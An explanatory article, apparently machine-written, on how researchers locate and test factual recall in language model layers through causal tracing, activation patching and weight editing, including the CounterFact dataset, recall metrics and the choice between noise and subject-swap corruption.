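# Testing whether interventions in a language model's layers change its later recall of facts

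## How a language model recalls a fact, and what it means to intervene on its layers

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training on large amounts of text enables it to complete many factual sentences correctly without consulting any document, an ability called factual recall. For example, it continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The network is a stack of layers, and since *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), many researchers have tried to find out which layers the recall of a given fact depends on. They intervene by changing what happens in one or more layers, then check whether the model still gives the same answers. This work has practical as well as scientific interest, because a developer who knew where a fact was stored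 could correct it when it is wrong or out of date, or remove it when it is dangerous, without training the model again.

### One prompt through the network

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt gives the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object. This format works well for facts with a single right answer, but poorly when the answer depends on something else, such as the date. The correct ending for "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) adds the year as a fourth element.

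Before the model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows "The Space Needle is in the city of" split into these tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, the, city, of. Two positions matter most in what follows: "le", the last token of the subject, and "of", the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

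Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through the layers in order. The larger GPT-2 model common in this research has 48 layers, GPT-J has 28 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to the vector that is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

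After layer 20, the vector at "le" is its starting vector plus everything that twenty attention parts and twenty MLPs have added at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It has several heads working in parallel, and at each position, each head brings in a weighted mixture of the contents of that position and all earlier ones, using weights it computes there. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers treat the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix responds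 to a pattern, such as the name of a building, and the second adds information associated with that pattern.

Attention in these models only draws on the current and earlier tokens, so the vector at "le" can't contain any information from "is in the city of", which comes later in the prompt. Anything the layers add at "le" about the Space Needle therefore can't depend on the prompt's mention of a city.

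After the last layer, the network converts the vector at "of" into one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the example from Hase and colleagues, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923. When they add random noise to the subject's starting vectors, that probability drops to 0.001, so the rest of the sentence is not enough to predict "Seattle" without the subject's name.

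A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the vectors it computes from a particular prompt, including the residual stream and the outputs of attention and the MLPs. "Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the link between the tower and the city has to come from the weights, and it can affect the answer only through the activations.

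### The three-stage account of recall

Most experiments in this area start from an account of recall that *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed. The example below applies it to the Space Needle.

1. In the early and middle layers, mainly through the MLPs, the vector at "le" gathers many attributes of the subject: perhaps that it is a tower, that it draws tourists, that it stands in Seattle.
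2. Information about the relation travels from "is in the city of" to the final token.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, Seattle, from the vector at "le".

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. To see what the subject's vector contained, they converted it into vocabulary scores partway through the network, as if that layer were the last. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top entries included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. They then measured what share of each subject's top 50 entries also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the MLP outputs at that position to zero over ten consecutive early layers reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention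 reduced it by less than 30%.

To test how information moves to the final token, the researchers blocked that token's attention to other positions over several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, but in earlier layers, which is why the relation arrives before the subject in this account. The evidence for the extraction step is that in 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention output at the final token had the model's eventual answer as its top vocabulary entry in at least one layer. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy that vector's top entry.

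These figures describe a tendency. The test found no extraction by attention in nearly a third of prompts, and converting a mid-network vector into vocabulary scores is an approximation that is least accurate in the early layers. It also remains partly unsettled where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues had proposed that middle-layer MLPs store them, based on causal tracing, which corrupts the subject and then restores chosen activations to see which ones bring back the answer. Geva and colleagues attributed storage to the early MLPs as well, and found some in attention. In 30% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's own weights encoded the link between the subject and the answer.

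Work on newer models has mostly upheld the order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters by copying the final token's vector from one prompt into another. When the receiving prompt asks for the capital of France, a vector from a prompt about the language of France can switch the answer to "French" from the early or middle layers onwards, depending on the model. A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan does not reliably switch the answer to "Tokyo" until 10 to 16 layers later. Swapping the country by copying the vector at its own token worked in 90 to 100% of cases in the early and middle layers, where swapping it at the final token worked in about 2.4%. Information about the country is therefore present from the start but does not control the output until later layers. Some of the prompts concerned plurals and past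 tenses, so the pattern may not be limited to facts.

The division of labour between MLPs and attention seems less well established. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The GPT and LLaMA results fitted the account that emphasises early MLPs, but early attention contributed more in the Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The main results come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with 100 facts each, and one test, which cut attention out of the restored run, did not show the expected loss. The findings are a reason not to assume that the GPT pattern holds for all models, but they are too limited to establish a different pattern for Qwen.

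Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, report evidence that the first stage happens early. They froze the subject's vector at successive layers to find the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But they call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading", partly because the layers a fact needs are often not adjacent. The final stage is also more complicated for facts that change with time. Niwa and colleagues found that when a prompt begins "In 2010", the year influences the answer both through the subject's vector, as the three-stage account would suggest, and through attention from the final token directly to the year.

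### Reading, changing a run and changing the model

A researcher can record a layer's vectors, intervene on them, or edit the layer's weights. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two. Recording copies the values of a vector without changing the computation. Intervening changes the vector at a chosen layer and lets the remaining layers compute from the changed version. Both leave the weights fixed, whereas editing the weights changes the model permanently.

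To read the model's state on a prompt about the Space Needle, a researcher might copy the vector at "le" after layer 15 and train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from such vectors which city a landmark is in. To change a run, the researcher might replace that vector with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and see whether the model's answer changes from "Seattle" to "Paris". To edit the weights, the researcher would alter an MLP matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris in every later prompt. Meng and colleagues use this last example for their editing method.

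The meaning of "later recall" depends on which of these interventions someone uses. When someone changes activations during a run, "later" refers to the layers above the change and the tokens after it. A change at "le" after layer 10 can affect "of" from layer 11 onwards. It cannot affect the activations at "le" in layer 9, or any at the earlier token "Space". A change at "of" after layer 20 can affect only the layers above it at that position and any text the model then generates.

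An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that an intervention's effect can be measured in later layers as well as in the final answer. They asked a small Qwen model which continent a country is in, and intervened on the vector at the end of the question. They took the difference between the vectors for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the part that already carried information about continents. They then reversed what was left, so that the vector pointed towards the other country. They measured the model's preference between "Africa" and "Asia", and how much the vectors in later layers resembled those for each continent. The reversal shifted both measures, so it had altered what the later layers retrieved as well as the final word.

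Once the run is over, the altered activations are gone. Ask about the Space Needle again in a fresh prompt and the model computes everything anew from the same weights, so it will answer "Seattle" as before. Nobody should report that as a failure of the intervention to affect later recall, since it could not have come out otherwise. (A long conversation is a borderline case: a follow-up question there consists of later tokens in the same run, and the change can still reach it if the software keeps the altered vectors.)

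After a weight edit, "later" covers every future question, so the researcher has to test more than the original one. Hase and colleagues give the example of editing the fact that Paris is located in France. The edit should carry over to the wording "Paris is situated in" but leave the answer for Marseille unchanged.

### Four questions about where a fact is

Papers in this field often speak of locating a fact, which can mean finding where the fact can be read, where the model uses it, where a change would alter it, or where it is stored. A layer can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

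Reading a layer with a probe shows only where the fact can be recovered. If a probe recovers "Seattle" from the vector at "le", that vector contains information that points to Seattle. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more. Later layers may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that is only correlated with the city.

Testing whether the model uses the information in its activations requires changing those activations during a run. If removing the information, or blocking its path to the final token, stops the model from answering correctly, then the answer depended on that information in that prompt. If the model still answers correctly, that is weaker evidence that it didn't use the information. The same survey points out that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may compensate for the loss.

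The most permissive of these questions is where a change would alter the answer, and both kinds of intervention are relevant to it. A large enough change to the activations in many places, including some that play little part in ordinary recall, will change the model's answer from "Seattle" to something else. Weight edits raise the same difficulty. Hase and colleagues found that the layers where causal tracing located a fact in GPT-J did not predict which layers were best to edit.

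A model stores facts in its weights, and none of the three acts directly shows where. Activations show what the weights produce for a given prompt, but not which weights hold the link between tower and city. A successful edit comes closer, but it shows only that a particular matrix can carry a new association, and the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

A wrong answer also doesn't show that a fact is missing from the weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it in the source. They counted it as known only if the model correctly answered four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could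 not recall 25 to 33% of them without first working through intermediate reasoning. Because the test uses only outputs, it gives evidence of whether a fact is stored but not where. Calderon and colleagues chose outputs partly because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of commercial models. They also consider it an open question how reliably methods that examine a model's internals can tell whether it has encoded a fact.

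## Choosing the facts and measuring recall

An intervention can stop a model from giving an answer only if the model would otherwise have given it. Before intervening, researchers therefore need to choose a set of facts, a way to check that the model recalls them, and a measure of how much its answers change. All three choices can affect which layers appear to matter.

### The CounterFact dataset

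Many experiments on factual recall take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records built to test weight edits. Meng and colleagues drew its facts from ParaRel, a collection with several hand-written phrasings for each relation, and gave each fact a false object taken from other answers to the same relation.

One record concerns Gazi University, which is headquartered in Ankara. The main prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the false object is Glasgow. The record also has two paraphrases of the prompt, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other subjects, such as the Turkish Historical Society, for which the true answer is also Ankara. The false objects make the test harder. Earlier benchmarks often tested changes to which the model already gave a high probability, so editing looked easier than it was.

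Researchers who only change activations use the same prompts and ignore the editing targets. Hase and colleagues caution that these short English prompts cover only a specific set of relations, and that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. The dataset also has only 749 distinct objects for more than 20,000 subjects, so a model that tends to give common answers will sometimes be right by chance.

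### Keeping only the facts a model knows

CounterFact contains many facts that a given model can't complete. In the records that Meng and colleagues used for testing, the unedited GPT-2 XL (the 48-layer model) gave the false object a higher probability than the true one 22.2% of the time, and GPT-J did so 16.3% of the time. If a model doesn't answer "Ankara" before an intervention, its failure to answer "Ankara" afterward isn't evidence about the layer. Researchers therefore keep only the facts that the model already completes correctly, though they disagree on what counts as correct.

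Hase and colleagues started with about a tenth of the dataset. They kept a fact if the correct object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated when it always chose the most probable next token. This left 652 facts, or 32.6% of those tested. Hochman and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the answer to be a single token that the model predicted immediately. They selected 2,000 such prompts for each of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

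The looser rule lets in facts whose answers have very little probability at the position where the experiment measures recall. For a test of erasing facts, Hase and colleagues required the true object to have a probability of at least 0.02 as the next token. Only 489 of the 652 "known" facts met that condition. For the other quarter, erasing the fact could lower that probability by less than 0.02.

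The single-token rule avoids this problem. It also avoids the ambiguity that can arise when a model produces a longer name in pieces. For example, given a prompt about where the band Don Broco started, Llama 2 7B produces "Bed", the beginning of "Bedford". But the rule excludes many long or unusual names, and which ones it excludes depends on the tokenizer. Two models can therefore end up with different sets of facts, and a difference between their layers may be partly due to the facts. Using only facts that qualify for both models would remove that doubt but would also make the sample smaller.

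Results obtained with any such filter cover only facts that the model recalls readily, from one particular wording, usually with a short answer. Calderon and colleagues found that even the strongest models encode some facts that they fail to recall directly, and the results don't cover those facts.

The filter also makes damage easier to see than improvement. Suppose an intervention changes answers at random, corrupting some and correcting others. If the test set contains only facts the model already gets right, the corrections can't show up and the intervention looks purely harmful. A second set of facts that the model gets wrong would reveal the corrections.

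### Recall or a good guess

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model might complete with "Sweden" because it has learned where Lindgren was born, or because her name sounds Swedish.

An analysis of the 1,209 CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL gets right under the filter of Meng and colleagues found that a surface cue could have produced the answer for 510 of them. The cue was the wording of the prompt in 335 cases, the person's name in 155 and both in 20. About 365 facts concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Only about 478 facts had a well-known subject and no detected cue.

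These counts are rough and could be too high or too low. A cue shows that the model could have guessed the answer, but the model may also know it. For example, it may know that a Japanese novelist is Japanese even if it could infer this from the name. The cue detectors also miss some cases. Because CounterFact has only one main prompt per fact, the researchers could not check whether the answers to the remaining 478 were stable.

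It matters whether a model recalls a fact or guesses it, because interventions in its layers give different results in the two cases. Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The recall set contained prompts about well-known subjects that the model answered correctly and consistently, with no detected cue to guess from. The heuristics set used invented subjects, such as "Hirashima Hideyoshi", whom GPT-2 XL took to be a citizen of Japan. The guesswork set used obscure subjects for which the model's answers changed with the wording.

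Causal tracing on the recall set found the pattern that Meng and colleagues had reported, a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. For guesses, the late layers at the final token mattered most, and for invented subjects no position stood out. When the researchers mixed the three sets in roughly equal parts, the average again showed the middle-layer peak, although two thirds of the prompts did not show it on their own. An average over a mixed set can therefore show a pattern that only a minority of its prompts have.

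I would not read the contrast as purely one of mechanism.

 

Within each set, the results also differed between answers with high and low probability, so part of the contrast between the sets may reflect the model's confidence. The recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 distinct facts, each worded in several ways.

Researchers can screen for guesses with a few extra runs per fact. Most of these checks come from Saynova and colleagues:

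- Replace the subject with a pronoun. If the answer is among the top ten predictions for "She was born in", the wording alone may supply it.
- Ask about the name alone, with a prompt such as "Lindgren is a common name in the following country:", and see whether the answer is again in the top ten.
- Look for the answer inside the subject's name.
- Vary the wording. Their recall set required the answer to be among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases.
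- Add noise to the subject's starting vectors. An answer that survives probably doesn't depend on the subject.

On the 1,209 CounterFact facts, noise raised the answer's probability in 22 cases and cut it by less than 40% in another 37. Some of those prompts give the answer away, such as one that ends "plays the sport of ice". The filter can introduce these clues because Meng and colleagues let the model continue each prompt until it named the object, then used everything before the object as the new prompt. In eight cases the continuation contained the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer made the sentence false.

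The answers to reversed questions, like those in the test by Calderon and colleagues, should be harder to guess. A model could guess that an author with a Swedish-sounding name is from Sweden, but many authors are from Sweden, so the country alone doesn't identify one.

Strict screening narrows the sample even further, leaving mostly famous subjects whose names don't hint at the answer. An alternative is to keep all the facts and report results separately for flagged and unflagged ones.

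### Four ways to measure a change

The simplest measure is the answer probability, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The other common measures use either the whole set of probabilities or the scores behind them. Researchers call the scores that go into softmax logits. The logit difference compares the right answer with a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit(right) − logit(wrong) = ln [P(right) / P(wrong)]

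The two forms are equal because softmax divides both answers by the same total. The wrong answer might be CounterFact's false object or the right answer for another subject.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the model's full output before and after the intervention, summing over every token w in the vocabulary:

KL divergence = sum of P_before(w) × ln [P_before(w) / P_after(w)]

It is zero if the probabilities do not change. Finally, top-1 change records whether the intervention changes the most probable token. Over a set of facts, it is the share of answers that changed.

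Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90, "Portland" 0.05, and everything else, treated as one token, 0.05. After an intervention, these probabilities become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Seattle" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Logit difference, "Seattle" minus "Portland" | 2.89 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0 | 0.24 |
| Top-1 answer | Seattle | Seattle |

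Three of the measures show a substantial effect, but top-1 change shows none. Hochman and colleagues judge their interventions by whether the model's answer stays the same, so they would count a shift like this one as no change. That suits their question of whether a set of layers is enough to produce the answer, but it works less well for finding which layers contribute. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that many components usually contribute a little each, so a discrete measure may attribute the whole effect to whichever one happens to push the answer over the threshold.

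The continuous measures also have problems. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference is steadier and ignores anything that raises both cities' logits equally, but it can also improve because the wrong answer's logit fell while the right answer's stayed the same. Damage that flattens the model's output can have this effect, so checking the two logits separately is useful. KL divergence reflects every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and they trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

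### How much of the answer comes back

For causal tracing, the natural measure is how much of the probability lost to the corruption returns with the restoration. Hase and colleagues calculate it as

restored share = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

In their Space Needle example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. Suppose that restoring one layer's activations brings it up to 0.50, a value chosen for illustration:

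(0.50 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.499 / 0.922 = 0.54

So the restoration recovers 54% of the lost probability. A score of 0 means it had no effect, and a score of 1 means it recovered all of the lost probability.

Dividing in this way puts confident and uncertain answers on the same scale. In a plain average of probability changes, facts with confident answers count for more because their probabilities can fall further. When Saynova and colleagues normalised the results for their mixed set, the peak at the last subject token became weaker.

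The formula can give extreme values when the corruption barely affected the answer's probability. If the clean probability is 0.03, the corrupted one 0.02 and the restored one 0.05, the share is 3, or 300% of a loss of one percentage point. Saynova and colleagues cap the values at −1 and 1. Another option is to drop facts on which the corruption had little effect. Those facts are suspect anyway, since the answer may not depend on the subject.

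### When the measures disagree

The choice of measure can change an experiment's conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, and then restored MLP outputs at each token position, five adjacent layers at a time. They summed the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens.

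The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Corrupting the subject with noise instead lowered these ratios to 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had a larger effect than the last one when measured by logit difference.

The apparent concentration of recall at the last subject token is therefore partly due to the use of probability, which magnifies some effects and shrinks others depending on the starting point. We still can't tell which result is right, because nobody has an independent record of where the recall took place. A claim that recall is concentrated at one position is more convincing if it holds under both measures.

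Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. Some components do this consistently, and restoring one in a corrupted run should lower the answer's probability. But a probability can't fall below zero. In the Space Needle example the corrupted probability is already only 0.001, so even the most harmful component could lower the restored share only to about −0.001, while a helpful one could raise it to 1.

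Zhang and Nanda found a real case where measuring probability missed attention heads in a smaller GPT-2 model. The model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier work had identified two heads that make the right name less likely. The corrupted run gave that name an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score below −0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and one of the two heads scored −0.022, so it was missed. Logit difference has no such lower limit, and using it detected both heads. With a stronger corruption, which cut the probability to 0.0005, measuring probability missed both.

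### Scoring a weight edit

A weight edit needs different measures, because its purpose is to install a new answer and leave other facts alone. Researchers usually report three scores: rewrite for the original prompt, paraphrase for other wordings, and neighbourhood for similar subjects that should keep their old answer. In the versions that Hase and colleagues use, all three track the probability P of the new, false object before and after the edit:

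rewrite or paraphrase score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

neighbourhood score = 1 − |P_after − P_before| / (0.5 + |P_before − 0.5|)

The first formula gives the gain as a share of the largest possible gain, and researchers average it over the available paraphrases. The second formula's denominator is the largest possible change in either direction, so a score of 1 means that the neighbour's probability didn't move. The table uses invented probabilities to apply both formulas to an edit that moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

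| Score | Prompt | P("Glasgow") before | P("Glasgow") after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95 |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.69 / 0.99 = 0.70 |
| Neighbourhood | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 − 0.20 / 0.99 = 0.80 |

Meng and colleagues originally used a simpler pass/fail test. An edit succeeds on the main prompt or a paraphrase if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, and on a neighbour if the old object stays more probable. The score is the share of prompts that pass. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still uses this test on 1,000 CounterFact records, including one that changes the singer Selma Kurz's place of work from Vienna to London. The score is easy to understand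 but hides partial damage. For example, the prompt about the Turkish Historical Society would pass if Ankara still had a probability of 0.40 after the edit, even though Glasgow's probability rose from 0.01 to 0.21.

No single score is enough to judge an edit. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J by ordinary further training on the new fact, the edit succeeded on the main prompt in 100% of cases, but only 10.3% of neighbourhood prompts passed. The baseline for neighbourhood prompts is the unedited model's 83.0%, because GPT-J already got some of them wrong before the edit.

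An edit can damage neighbouring facts and still get a perfect neighbourhood score. The version from Hase and colleagues measures only the probability of "Glasgow", so an edit that made the model place the Turkish Historical Society in Istanbul could still score close to 1. The edit would also meet the pass mark as long as Ankara stayed more probable than Glasgow. Checking the neighbours' top-1 answers as well would catch the error. The prompts can also be too easy, so *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt and checks whether the model then gives the new answer there too.

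## Changing activations during a single run

With a set of known facts and a measure of recall, a researcher can change activations and observe the effect on the answer. The best-known procedure is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed for facts. Almost every later method involves some of the same choices, such as how to corrupt the prompt and what to replace an activation with.

### The three runs of causal tracing

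1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves the activations at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens and lets the model continue. Without a usable subject, it will usually get the answer wrong.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the researcher adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one layer and token, with its saved clean value. The remaining layers compute from this mixture of clean and corrupted activations.

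If "Seattle" becomes more probable in the third run than in the second, the restored activation carried information that the answer depends on. The researcher maps these effects by repeating the third run for each combination of layer and token. For this nine-token prompt in a 48-layer model, mapping the residual stream alone takes 432 runs.

The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and averaged over ten draws for each prompt. At a third of that strength, the answer's probability fell too little to reveal any effect of restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that even slightly weaker noise can let the model recover the right answer without restoration.

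### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, so restoration could recover about 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the average gains, with layers numbered from 0.

| Restored activation | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Gain in percentage points |
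|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last of the subject | around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last of the subject | not given | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten adjacent layers | Last of the prompt | around 32 | 8.0 |

A strong effect at the end of the prompt was unsurprising, since restoring the final token's last vector necessarily brings back the clean answer. The new finding was an earlier peak at the last token of the subject, where restoring one vector in a middle layer recovered nearly half of the lost probability. The MLPs contributed much more to this peak than attention did. Restoring a single layer's MLP output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten layers' outputs at a time.

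The last subject token might stand out only because it is the last one with added noise. To check this, the researchers also added noise to the following token. The effects became somewhat smaller, but the peak stayed where it was.

Some cases differ from the average. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo, restoring the activations at "Mitsubishi" matters, but restoring those at "Electric" does not. For Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows". In both cases the first word already identifies the company, so the model may hardly need the rest of the name.

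### Severing the MLPs

A restored vector at the last subject token passes through all the later MLPs at that position. Restoring it could therefore help the model recall the fact either because the vector already contains the fact or because it contains a clean version of the name, from which later MLPs can retrieve the fact. Meng and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by restoring the vector while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values.

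With the MLPs severed in this way, restoring a vector from the lowest layers lost its effect, but restoring one from a higher layer worked almost as well as before. The early vectors therefore affect the answer only through the middle-layer MLPs, while the later ones already contain what those MLPs have added. Severing attention instead produced no such contrast between layers. The contrast is stronger evidence for the role of the MLPs than the peak alone, because it shows at which depth the answer stops depending on them.

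This test failed to confirm the role of early attention in the small Qwen models that Choe and colleagues traced. They concluded that severing had not suppressed attention well enough. They then set attention outputs to zero over five layers at a time, which supported a role for early attention. The severing test may instead have failed because the restored vector had other ways to affect the answer.

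Larger models look more like GPT-2. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found the main early effect in the MLPs at the last subject token in both. Attention also made a secondary early contribution in Qwen. They also traced two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in blanked-out words using the text on both sides. The early peak appeared in the same place, even though the vector there can draw on the rest of the sentence in these models. The peak was weaker than in the matching ordinary model, even when the researchers compared only facts that the two models predicted with equal confidence.

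### Noise or another subject

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by swapping in another subject instead of adding noise. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each restored activation has a matching position. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum gives the model an ordinary sentence with a specific answer, "Rome", that is wrong for the original prompt, whereas adding noise gives it vectors that correspond to no word.

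Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on their 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but only a faint one when they swapped subjects, whether they measured probability or logit difference. The noise peak was two to five times higher across the window sizes they tried.

They attribute this to noise taking the model outside its normal inputs, so that some components stop working normally. If so, restoring an activation no longer tests its role in ordinary recall. Their evidence comes from the earlier task with the smaller GPT-2 model, in which John and Mary go to the office and John gives a book to Mary. Certain attention heads copy the right name into the answer, and on clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John"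 the right answer, and the heads switch to that name, so the mechanism still works. With noise on the second "John", the heads' attention splits almost evenly, 0.26 to 0.21.

The damage from noise also limits how much restoration can recover. Another group of heads sends the copying heads information about which name not to copy. Restoring this group's outputs recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49).

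Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. Swapping sometimes gives the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly the same results. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible and using noise where no similar subject of the right length exists.

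The maps are also likely to differ because a swap leaves in place everything that the two subjects share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country the person leads. Restoration can reveal components that distinguish the two people, but not those that represent the subject as a political leader or the answer as a country. Noise removes much of this shared information too, so some of the taller peak it produces may come from components that restore "this is a famous landmark" rather than "this is in Paris". A tall peak that appears only with noise is therefore weak evidence that a particular fact depends on a few layers.

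Researchers still use both matched prompts and noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark for methods of locating computations. Every evaluation in it uses activations from a second, matched prompt, and the benchmark fixes the prompt pairs in advance so that results are comparable. Park and Jo used noise in 2026, as did the studies of mixture-of-experts and speech models described below.

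### Restoring and disrupting

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. A researcher can also do the reverse, putting corrupted activations into a clean run and checking whether the model loses the correct answer. The first method tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while the second tests whether the component is necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to explain why the two methods can give different results.

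Suppose heads A and B in one model can each carry "Seattle" to the final token, and either one is enough to produce the answer. In another model, head C carries the subject and head D carries the relation, and the answer needs both. Suppose also that the corruption disrupts both heads in each model.

| Intervention | A and B, either is enough | C and D, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | Answer returns | Answer still wrong |
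| Restore both heads | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Disrupt one head in the clean run | Answer survives | Answer lost |
| Disrupt both heads | Answer lost | Answer lost |

A researcher who only restores heads one at a time will find A and B but miss C and D. One who only disrupts them will find C and D but conclude that A and B do nothing. The second mistake matters most for anyone interpreting an absent effect, because a model that still answers correctly may simply have a spare. (Some components also become more active when another fails, which researchers call self-repair.)

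A further complication is that restoring one component can repair a prediction that depends on more than one. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented network that completes the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to predict "Prize". Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction, but restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because its clean value was computed from the head's clean output.

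The same applies to the vector at layer 15 in GPT-2 XL. Its clean value includes the contributions of all earlier layers, so the gain of 8.7 points shows that the needed information is present by layer 15, but not that layer 15 supplied it.

Which activations count as sufficient also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When only the subject is corrupted, the words "is in the city of" remain intact, so the test shows little about where the model handles the relation.

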